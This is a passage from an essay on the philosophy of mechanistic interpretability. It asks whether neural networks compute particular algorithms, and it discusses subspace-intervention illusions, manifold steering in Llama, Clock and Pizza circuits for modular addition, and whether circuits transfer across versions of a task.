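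Saying that the network made an error means choosing the simpler, less accurate description, and that choice needs a reason. Geiger and colleagues suggest that ascribing simpler algorithms may, as a general practice, lead to better predictions. But if simplicity were the only criterion, whether the network made an error would depend on how long we watched it, and it shouldn't. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, so naming one exception takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If we leave the exception out and instead record each time the network breaks the rule, which happens on 1% of random pairs, the record takes about 0.08 bits per pair. The simpler description and its record are therefore shorter in total for the first 80 or so observations, and longer after that.

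Prediction on new kinds of input gives a better reason. If the same part also compares letters and shapes correctly, "equal" explains why, and the exception for 3 and 8 adds nothing to that explanation. Geiger and colleagues note that some philosophers accept claims about representation only when the supposed representations play a central role in how a system generalises.

Another reason comes from how the rest of the network uses the state. *The Concept of Representation in ML* holds that the parts of a system that use a representation help determine its function. When the state is "match", later layers proceed as if the digits were equal. The network's answer is then right if the digits are equal and wrong if they are, say, 3 and 8. We can then say that the state represents equality because equality is the condition under which using the state this way gives the right answer. This reason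 doesn't depend on simplicity, but it requires a standard of success.

Training could supply that standard, since it shaped the state by rewarding right answers. But what a state represents would then depend on its history. Philosophers test this idea with Swampman, an imaginary creature that forms by chance as an exact physical copy of a person. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states would not immediately have settled content. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce GPT-2's exact weights, the copy's activations might represent nothing at first, even though no experiment on the two networks could reveal the difference.

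Geiger and colleagues also mention a possibility that depends on the system's future instead of its past. If the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler algorithm may be an ideal that the system is moving towards. A network with fixed weights does not tend to correct such errors by itself, but a system built around it might.

### Swaps that work through an unused route

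A test of use can also fail because the intervention activates something that is normally inactive in the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised this problem for interventions that swap a subspace (one or more directions in a layer's activations) instead of whole units. Distributed alignment search is one method that uses such swaps.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. It receives a number x and should return it:

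u1 = x, u2 = 0, u3 = x

output = 2·u2 + u3

On ordinary inputs, the output depends only on u3, because u1 has no outgoing connections and u2 is always zero. A researcher could run the network on x = 1 and swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction in which u1 and u2 rise together. The average of the two units is 0.5 at x = 1 and 2.5 at x = 5, so the swap adds 2 to both.

| Run | u1 | u2 | u3 | Output |
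|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, with the shared direction of u1 and u2 taken from x = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| x = 1, with u1 and u2 both taken whole from x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the swapped direction combines a unit that carries x but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but never carries x. Makelov and colleagues call the route through the second unit a dormant parallel pathway. The swap is misleading because it produces exactly the output that the source input calls for, which looks like a perfect result. Removing the information along this direction would mislead us in the same way. If the inputs average 3, replacing the value along the direction with its average makes the output 3 for every input, as though the network had lost all information about x.

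Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers who use subspace swaps need additional evidence that they have found the right subspace, not that the swaps are useless. The last row of the table shows one such check, in which the effect disappears when the researcher swaps both units whole.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and others argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues reported in practice to how those researchers had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

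The dispute is unresolved. In 2026, Lin and Liu still listed the absence of a dormant route among the assumptions a researcher must defend. Even if Wu and others are right about the definition, a swap like the one in the third row can't show that the network uses the direction, because it puts the network in a state that no input produces. It shows that a researcher can control the output through that direction, but the network itself never does.

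### Relations that the system exploits

Internal states can represent things individually or through their relations to one another, as positions on a map do. In Shea's account, internal states represent things by standing in exploitable relations to the world and helping the system perform a task. One such relation is correlation, which a probe can detect. Another is correspondence, where relations among the states match relations among the things they represent.

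A correspondence between an internal state and something else is weak evidence that the state represents that thing, unless the system uses the correspondence. Suppose a clerk keeps a drawer of cards, one for each battle in a war, in order of date. If the clerk finds each card by a coloured tag, shuffling the cards would do no harm. But if the clerk answers "which battle came next?" by taking the next card, shuffling them would produce wrong answers.

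GPT-2 doesn't seem to rely on the numerical ordering of start years in its activations, since it did almost as well without that ordering. To show that a network uses an order, a researcher has to change a state's position in that order and check that the network's behaviour changes to match.

### Moving activations along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried something close to this on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar ones about months, letters and people's ages. The experiment had four steps:

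1. Average the activations at layer 28 over all questions that have the same answer, which gives one point for each answer.
2. Fit a smooth curve through these points. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
3. Fit a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.
4. Replace the model's activations with a series of points along the first curve, from Tuesday to Friday for example, and record the outputs. For comparison, do the same along a straight line between the two ends.

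When the activations followed the curve, the probability shifted steadily from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Following the curve also kept the outputs closer to the model's normal ones, which the table shows as a lower distance.

| Task | Distance from normal outputs, curve | Distance from normal outputs, straight line | Fit of reverse search to the curve (R²) | Fit of straight line to the curve (R²) |
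|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For the last two columns, Wurgaft and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay closer to the original curve than a straight line did, though the result was less convincing for ages.

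Some of the agreement is built in, because Wurgaft and colleagues used their knowledge of the calendar and the alphabet to choose the order in which the curve passes through the points. A curve through the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday will produce those answers in whatever order it passes through them. The same applies to their finding that distances along the two curves are highly correlated (0.89 to 0.999). Both distances grow with each step along the same chosen order, so they would tend to correlate whatever that order was.

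The behaviour between the points is better evidence, because nothing guarantees that the model will give sensible answers there. The reverse search is also informative, because many different activations might have produced the desired outputs, and the search could have found some far from the curve. However, Wurgaft and colleagues confined the search to 32 of the 64 dimensions they had used to fit the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes one source of built-in agreement by replacing the hand-ordered curve with paths along a surface recovered from the activations without labels, but it still uses the original curve of outputs as its standard.

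Better steering along a curve than along a straight line doesn't show that the curve represents anything. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial surfaces, using two groups of points with random noise. Curved steering worked better when the surface was strongly curved, while stronger straight steering moved points further off the surface. The points didn't represent anything, so the advantage came from the surface's shape alone.

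Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a language model on an order it could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and made prompts from random walks between neighbouring squares. Predicting the next word therefore requires information about which words are neighbours. The researchers fitted a surface to the activations and moved along it in one direction at a time, which shifted the model's predictions along a single column or row of the grid. This is closer to what Shea requires than the weekday result, because the task depends on which squares are next to each other. However, a separate list of neighbours for each word could also support the task, and the researchers again used the known position of each square to fit the surface.

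A last experiment used a network that predicts the next video frame of a car trying to climb out of a valley. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, but Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the network's "output" position from the same activations used for the first curve, so the predicted frames are more independent evidence. These frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill as the activations moved along the curve, while on the straight line the car blurred and then jumped.

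Staying on the curve also reduces the risk of activating an unused route. In the three-unit network, every ordinary state has the form (x, 0, x), so moving along that line never switches on u2. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting curves and surfaces to naturally occurring activations could also help rule out the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues. Those maps rely on states that no input produces, and the fitted curves and surfaces would exclude such states.

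In the weekday task, the points on the curve are answers, and the layer is close to the output. Moving the activations from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" changes what the model is about to say, but it doesn't show that the model used the order of the days to work out its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate intermediate quantities. A stronger test would move the starting day along its own curve at an earlier layer, leave "four days after" unchanged, and check that the answer moves by the same number of days. Networks that do arithmetic with circular number codes allow this kind of test.

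## Whether networks that add correctly compute addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds with a circular number code. It receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and should return the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

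Correct answers on the held-out pairs rule out the simplest kind of lookup table. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that there is no particular reason to expect a network that has only memorised its training pairs to succeed on new ones, whereas a rule covers every pair. This test is hard to run on GPT-2's greater-than circuit, because GPT-2's training data probably included every start year.

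### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network then takes these steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which place each number on a circle.
2. The attention heads and MLP combine these values by the school formulas for the sum of two angles: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
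3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 shows why one frequency isn't enough. The answer is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so the angles for 5 and 4 are 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. They add up to 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9 degrees, which is the angle for 2.

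| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone puts the right answer 0.38 ahead of its neighbours, and adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015. Several frequencies help because each puts different wrong answers close to the right one.

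### The evidence for the angles

Nanda and colleagues began by looking for waves in the network's weights. Any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and an arbitrary pattern would use many of the 56 available frequencies. The network's embedding uses six, and later parts of the network rely on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The weights that turn MLP activations into scores depend almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores.

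They also intervened on the MLP activations. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 nearly follow a formula with only one frequency. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss (the measure of error used in training) rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell to half its original value.

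These results support a claim about procedure much better than a faithfulness score does, because they cover the embedding, the neurons and the output weights separately. They resemble the replacement tests Palumbo and colleagues later formalised, in which a network continues from the value an explanation predicts for the current input. An interchange intervention would go further. For example, one could replace the angle for 50 with the angle for 60 and check that the answer rises by 10.

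The study also found a period when the network contained both a table and a procedure. During roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 it built the angle procedure, although its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. It then shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues tracked these changes by deleting the five frequencies from the scores on the training pairs. The deletion should do little harm to memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, but should ruin answers that come from the angles. In the middle period, the deletion did more and more harm while the network's ordinary performance hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would have missed the change of method.

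### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the procedure above the Clock and argued that some networks use another, the Pizza. They trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, in which the attention weights depend on the input. The other used constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the two embeddings.

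The Pizza begins with the same circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the modulo-7 example, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies at 231.4 degrees, and so does the midpoint between 6 and 3. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the opposite side, at 51.4 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and pairs with other sums have midpoints on other lines. The network must identify the line, which it can do by doubling the midpoint's angle, since 231.4 and 51.4 both double to 102.9 degrees. Networks can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply one input's values by the other's.

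The two procedures give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle.

| Sum modulo 7 | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
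| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

On a circle with an even number of points, the Pizza can fail completely. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is at the centre and carries no information about the sum. A network can make up for this with other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of sums correctly when reduced to one circle and 91.4% with three.

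Two measures distinguish the procedures. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's score depends mainly on the difference between a and b, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes to the two embeddings affect the scores. The effects must be the same if the network starts by averaging the embeddings. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the standard one.

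A formula for the wrong procedure can still explain most of the variance in a network's scores. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial examples, where waves of the Clock type explain 81% of the variance in a pure Pizza and vice versa. This is because the two formulas differ by a factor whose average is 0.64 and whose average square is 0.5, and 0.64² / 0.5 is about 0.81.

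Interchange-intervention accuracy wouldn't help much in distinguishing the Pizza from the Clock. Suppose a researcher studying addition modulo 7 replaces the combined value for 1 + 1 with the one for 6 + 3. The answer stays 2 under either procedure, but the score for 2 falls from 1 to 0.22 under the Pizza and doesn't change under the Clock. To distinguish them, the test has to compare scores as well as answers.

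Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those procedures for later work.

### Two procedures or one

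McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They trained transformers of both kinds, as well as networks without attention, and fitted formulas to individual neurons. In the first layer, the total input to nearly every neuron was close to a simple sum,

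cos(wa + a fixed angle) + cos(wb + a fixed angle)

which contains no product of a's and b's values. Nanda and colleagues had fitted formulas that do contain such products. But they fitted the neurons' outputs after ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs before it. ReLU bends a simple sum in a way that introduces products, so both fits can be right.

McCracken and colleagues compare the procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a set called a coset, and the answer is the number that the cosets share. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use approximate cosets instead. Each neuron is active when the answer lies in a certain stretch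 of its circle, and neurons with different frequencies are active for different sets of numbers. Only the right answer scores highly on every circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

This description is general enough to cover both procedures. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. On that view, Zhong and colleagues found two implementations of one algorithm. Whether this counts as agreement depends on how much detail a claim about procedure should include. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo disagree with their critics over the same question about logic gates.

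In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer have the same internal geometry. They took the two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and plotted each group's joint state for every pair of inputs. If the attention layer had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point, and the points would form a circle. If it had averaged the two embeddings, the points would fill a disc. Both networks produced a disc, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance.

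They explain the disc with a theorem. Each neuron's formula contains two fixed angles, one for each input. If these are equal, the neurons' joint state forms a disc, and if they are independent, it forms the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the Clock's circle. In hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of transformer had nearly equal angles. The doughnut appeared in networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

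Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally. A companion abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, makes the more careful claim that both kinds of transformer have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like products of a's and b's values in later layers and in the scores. So Nanda and colleagues seem to have been right that the network computes the cosine and sine of w(a+b), but the idea that attention does the multiplying looks wrong.

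Zhong and colleagues had inferred the procedure mainly from the scores and their sensitivity to the embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reached a different conclusion by looking directly at the stage where the two procedures should first diverge, using all the relevant neurons together. The difference between the two networks' distance irrelevance scores, 0.17 and 0.85, still needs an explanation, even if both networks start from a disc. *Grokking Can Be Steered* still treats the Pizza as a separate alternative, and reports that its own networks, which score between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, don't use it.

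### What makes a token stand for 7

All these networks compute addition if fitting the input-output map is enough. They also come close to meeting the stricter requirement that their steps match an algorithm, although the accepted description of those steps has changed. Shagrir's account also requires the inputs and outputs to represent numbers, and nothing inside the networks seems to guarantee that they do.

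Each token the networks receive is just a position in a list. If we multiply every label by 3 in the modulo-7 example, the tokens for 5, 4 and 2 are relabelled 1, 5 and 6, and the sum is still right, since 1 + 5 = 6. Any multiplier from 1 to 6 works, because ma + mb = m(a+b). With modulus 113, there are 112 such labellings. The token for 0 keeps its label under all of them, since it is the only token that can be added to any other without changing it. But for each of the other 112 tokens, some labelling makes it stand for 7. The four-token device could be relabelled in the same way, but with far fewer options.

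The circles in Nanda and colleagues' network give no reason to prefer the usual labelling either, since none of the five has the numbers in counting order. The neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105 on the circle for frequency 14, and 42 and 71 on the circle for frequency 35. McCracken and colleagues relied on the freedom to choose a labelling when they relabelled the inputs to make neurons with different frequencies look alike.

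Freeborn answers that conventions, which he calls bridge principles, connect the network to arithmetic. They assign a token to each input number and a number to each output position, and they count the highest score as the answer. He holds that these conventions determine that the network is adding modulo 113 rather than carrying out some other transformation, and he admits that this interpretation depends heavily on them. On this view, the tokens stand for numbers because the experimenters set up the task that way. Shagrir could accept that for an artificial system. Egan requires only some mapping from the network's states to numbers under which it adds, so the existence of 112 such mappings is not a problem for her account.

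As with the four-token device, relabelling can turn multiplication into addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, with the architecture and training settings used by Nanda and colleagues. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. Relabelling each token with its exponent turns the multiplication table modulo 113 into the addition table modulo 112. For example, 9 × 27 = 243, which is 17 modulo 113, becomes 2 + 3 = 5.

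Earlier studies arranged the tokens in numerical order and found waves of every frequency, which suggested that multiplication needs a more complicated procedure than addition. When Nguyen arranged the tokens by exponent, only four frequencies stood out. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons responded mostly to a single frequency, compared with none in numerical order. Nguyen concludes that the network adds exponents using angles.

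The evidence is patterns in the weights and activations, without the interventions that Nanda and colleagues used. About 80% of training runs showed the pattern. If the conclusion is right, the embedding works as a table that gives each token the angle for its exponent, and the later layers do what they would do in a network that adds. It would then be correct both to call the later layers an adder and to call the whole network a multiplier.

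### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that obeys a few rules. Another example is the set of ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after another. Unlike in addition, the order usually matters.

According to McCracken and colleagues, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve all such tasks by one generalisation of adding angles. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a small table of numbers, and multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. Rearrangements also have matrices, so a network could combine two rearrangements by multiplying their matrices.

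In 2024 Stander and others analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets. Suppose the first rearrangement moves an object from place 1 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3. The combination then moves the object from place 1 to place 3, whatever happens to the other objects. All rearrangements that move place 1 to place 3 form a coset. Several such facts are enough to identify the combination, so a network could find it without multiplying matrices.

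McCracken and colleagues say that this refuted the claim that networks generally use the matrix method. They are not neutral, since their own theory extends the coset account to modular addition. Still, the case clearly illustrates non-identifiability, because two teams studied similar networks that gave the same answers and attributed different procedures to them. A method that works for every group is only a candidate for what a particular network does, though the matrix account was attractive because it extended a mechanism already found in modular addition. Wu and others sought a unified account later in 2024. McCracken and colleagues now conjecture that exact or approximate cosets explain networks trained on any group, but they tested this only on modular addition and took the results on rearrangements from Stander and others.

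### Sums in language models

A language model that learns addition from general text has to give 14 for 8 + 6 instead of wrapping around at some modulus, which leaves less freedom about what the tokens stand for. Suppose the tokens for 0 to 198 must each stand for a different whole number in that range, and every sum within the range must come out right. If the token for 1 stood for 2, the token for 2 would have to stand for 4, and the token for 100 for 200, which is out of range. Only the usual labelling works, though the sums still don't determine what the model is counting.

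Freeborn reports that Nikankin and others (2025) found a "bag of heuristics" in the language models they examined, a collection of rules that each work for some cases. Nikankin and others concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor follow the general rule for addition. Suppose one group of neurons favours answers that end in 5, and another favours answers in the nineties. Together they pick out 95 without either group adding anything. The study covered only numbers small enough for the model to treat each as a single token, so its conclusion doesn't extend to sums that a model has to work out digit by digit.

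Whether this counts as computing addition depends on the standard. On the input-output view, the model adds if the rules together give the right answer throughout the tested range. A defender of causal abstraction would say that the model implements an algorithm for combining the rules, and that the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying misdescribes its steps. On Shagrir's account, a bag of heuristics can add if its overall mapping from inputs to outputs matches addition and its states represent numbers.

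According to McCracken and colleagues, the modular networks also combine partial information about the answer, so using many parts can't distinguish a heuristic from a procedure. Freeborn offers a better distinction, borrowed from the philosopher of science Ioannis Votsis. Evidence for one part of a unified theory supports the other parts, which isn't true of a "monstrous" theory. After grokking, the neurons for one frequency follow the same formula for every pair of numbers, so success on some pairs is evidence about the rest. In a bag of heuristics, success on sums in the nineties is little evidence about sums in the forties. Freeborn links this to reports that models fail more often on larger numbers, but the study he cites dates from 2019 and is weak evidence about current models.

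*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and others, published the same year, which found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" This was surprising because earlier work, including a 2025 study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, had shown that language models represent months, weekdays and hours on circles with 12, 7 and 24 positions. A model could add on each of these circles, as the modular networks do. If Feucht and others are right, Llama presumably adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts the result to February.

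Their finding also affects how to interpret the weekday loop that Wurgaft and colleagues steered in the same model. A researcher who saw only the loop might reasonably conclude that Llama adds modulo 7, which would fit every answer but be wrong about the procedure.

Egan and Shagrir could disagree about whether this mechanism computes "six months later" or only a sum, as they could about the greater-than circuit with years and prices. But if the mechanism receives only the number 8 from "August", the model represents months before it adds and after it adds, but not while it adds.

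## Whether a claim survives new inputs and a changed environment

The two accounts of how Llama adds months, on a circle of twelve or as ordinary numbers, agree about months but make different predictions elsewhere. If the model uses its ordinary addition for months, an edit that breaks its answer to 8 + 6 should also break its answer to "six months after August". Nobody has tested this prediction yet, but on one view of justification, a claim about what a network computes is only as good as its predictions about cases like this.

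### Judging a claim by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues come close to this view. They find it hard to see what more anyone could require than their minimal sense of implementing, which allows any translation, if the aim is only to explain one behaviour of one network on a fixed list of inputs. But researchers usually observe a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The tasks Geiger and colleagues name, such as summarising a text, also have no complete list of instances.

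Their example is a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Suppose the child checks each pair for sameness and then compares the results. If the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the original test did not measure the ability it was meant to. Some state in the child may still represent that two faces have the same expression, but it doesn't represent sameness in general.

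For the prediction about arrows to come true, the child has to sort the new objects into the states that already stand for "same" and "different". This is one reason the translation between system and algorithm matters. If an alignment map groups activations in a way the network never uses, nothing ensures that new inputs will fall into the right groups. The non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained illustrate this risk, since they failed on unfamiliar names.

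Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that neural networks have representations. According to Geiger and colleagues, he suggests that the states carrying content are something like sets of points in a group of neurons' activation space. They also cite him for the rule that representations must play a central role in how a network generalises. A set of points could play this role if a new input's activations fell among those for familiar inputs of the same kind, and later layers treated them the same way.

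Read strictly, the rule awkwardly implies that nobody could say a network trained on every pair of numbers modulo 113 represents numbers, because it has no new sums to generalise to. This would be true even if its weights were identical to those of a network that had learned from 30% of the pairs. Geiger and colleagues endorse the rule more cautiously, saying it is sensible when the aim is to predict unseen cases of a broad task.

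They also suggest why simple algorithms might predict well. Researchers look for compact descriptions of how to do a task, and there is some evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, so the description and the solution may match. This is only a tendency, and the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and others found in language models is a counterexample.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list more than a dozen virtues that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of them the most important for choosing between rivals:

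- **Simplicity:** This can mean the number of things the explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank explanations differently.
- **Fruitfulness:** This is the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody had when they devised it. Accuracy, by contrast, is the probability it gives to the data they did have.
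- **Being hard to vary:** No small edit to the explanation improves the balance between fit and complexity, measured as log(accuracy) − complexity.

GPT-2's greater-than circuit shows why the last of these is useful. Someone who claimed that the circuit computes "later than" could add exceptions for years BC and for prices. Each exception improves the fit but makes the explanation more complex. "Raises numbers above the number it receives" needs no exceptions, so it does better on this measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's discussion of the measure also mentions success with new data, but the formula uses only data already in hand. If a researcher adds an exception after every failure, the explanation will eventually fit all the data without having predicted any of it.

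Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations well for accuracy and poorly for fruitfulness. They count two kinds of new data towards fruitfulness: more data of the kind already seen, and data that a researcher seeks out to prove the explanation wrong. For example, two hundred new sentences about wars would have been very unlikely to count against the claim that GPT-2 computes "later than", but one set of BC dates did.

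### Changed inputs and a changed relation

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to test a claim and the inputs the claim is applied to. A researcher might find a circuit using sentences about wars, then apply the claim to sentences about reigns or sentences in the passive voice. The task still depends on the same relation, since a reign, like a war, ends later than it begins.

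The relation can also change while the network and its inputs stay the same. Suppose two historians give the same model the words "The war lasted from the year 264 to the year 2". One is studying the third century AD, so any two digits above 64 make sense. The other is studying Rome's first war with Carthage, which lasted from 264 to 241 BC, so she needs "41". A circuit that makes larger numbers more likely helps the first historian but not the second. The BC prompt that Hanna and colleagues used is a less pure example, because adding "BC" changes the input.

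The rival views describe the two runs as follows.

| View | What the circuit computes for AD | What it computes for BC |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the input-output map | "greater than" | "greater than" |
| Matching the steps of an algorithm | the same algorithm | the same algorithm |
| Egan's mechanism without content | "greater than" | "greater than" |
| Mirroring, if the states represent numbers | "greater than" | "greater than" |
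| Mirroring, if the states always represent years AD | "later than" | "later than", about the wrong years |
| Mirroring, if the states represent whichever years the user means | "later than" | "earlier than" |

The last row follows from Shagrir's definition. The circuit pairs 264 with the numbers from 265 to 299, and if these stand for years BC, all of them are earlier than 264 BC. The circuit would then perfectly compute a relation among years, but the opposite of the one the historian needs. The activations are the same in both runs, so the states could differ in content only if the content came from outside the network. Accounts on which a network's surroundings help determine what it computes could also treat the two runs differently.

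None of these answers helps the second historian. She couldn't have found the problem through any experiment on the network, because its outputs and its responses to every possible intervention are the same in both cases. She can only find it by comparing the endings with the dates of real wars. The changed calendar counts against the claim that the circuit computes "later than", since that claim is partly about calendars and can become false without any change in GPT-2. It doesn't count against a claim about procedure, because the network's behavior is the same.

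### Circuits tested on other versions of a task

Experiments on circuits mostly concern changed inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 versions of four tasks. Each version kept the relation between question and answer but changed the prompt's complexity, grammar or subject matter. The tasks were naming the indirect object, adding two numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes.

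They found a separate circuit for each version from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others, using GPT-2 small and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then tested the circuit from version A on version B:

shortfall = score of B's own circuit on B − score of A's circuit on B

Some shortfall could arise by chance, so they resampled the test prompts to measure how much a circuit's score varied on its own version. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than this variation.

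| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Some of its failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But a shortfall can exceed the noise floor and still be small. The noise floor accounts for chance variation in the choice of test prompts but not in the search, which might have found a different circuit with a fresh set of prompts.

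A one-way transfer has at least two explanations. The circuit that transfers may contain everything in the other circuit and more, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms.

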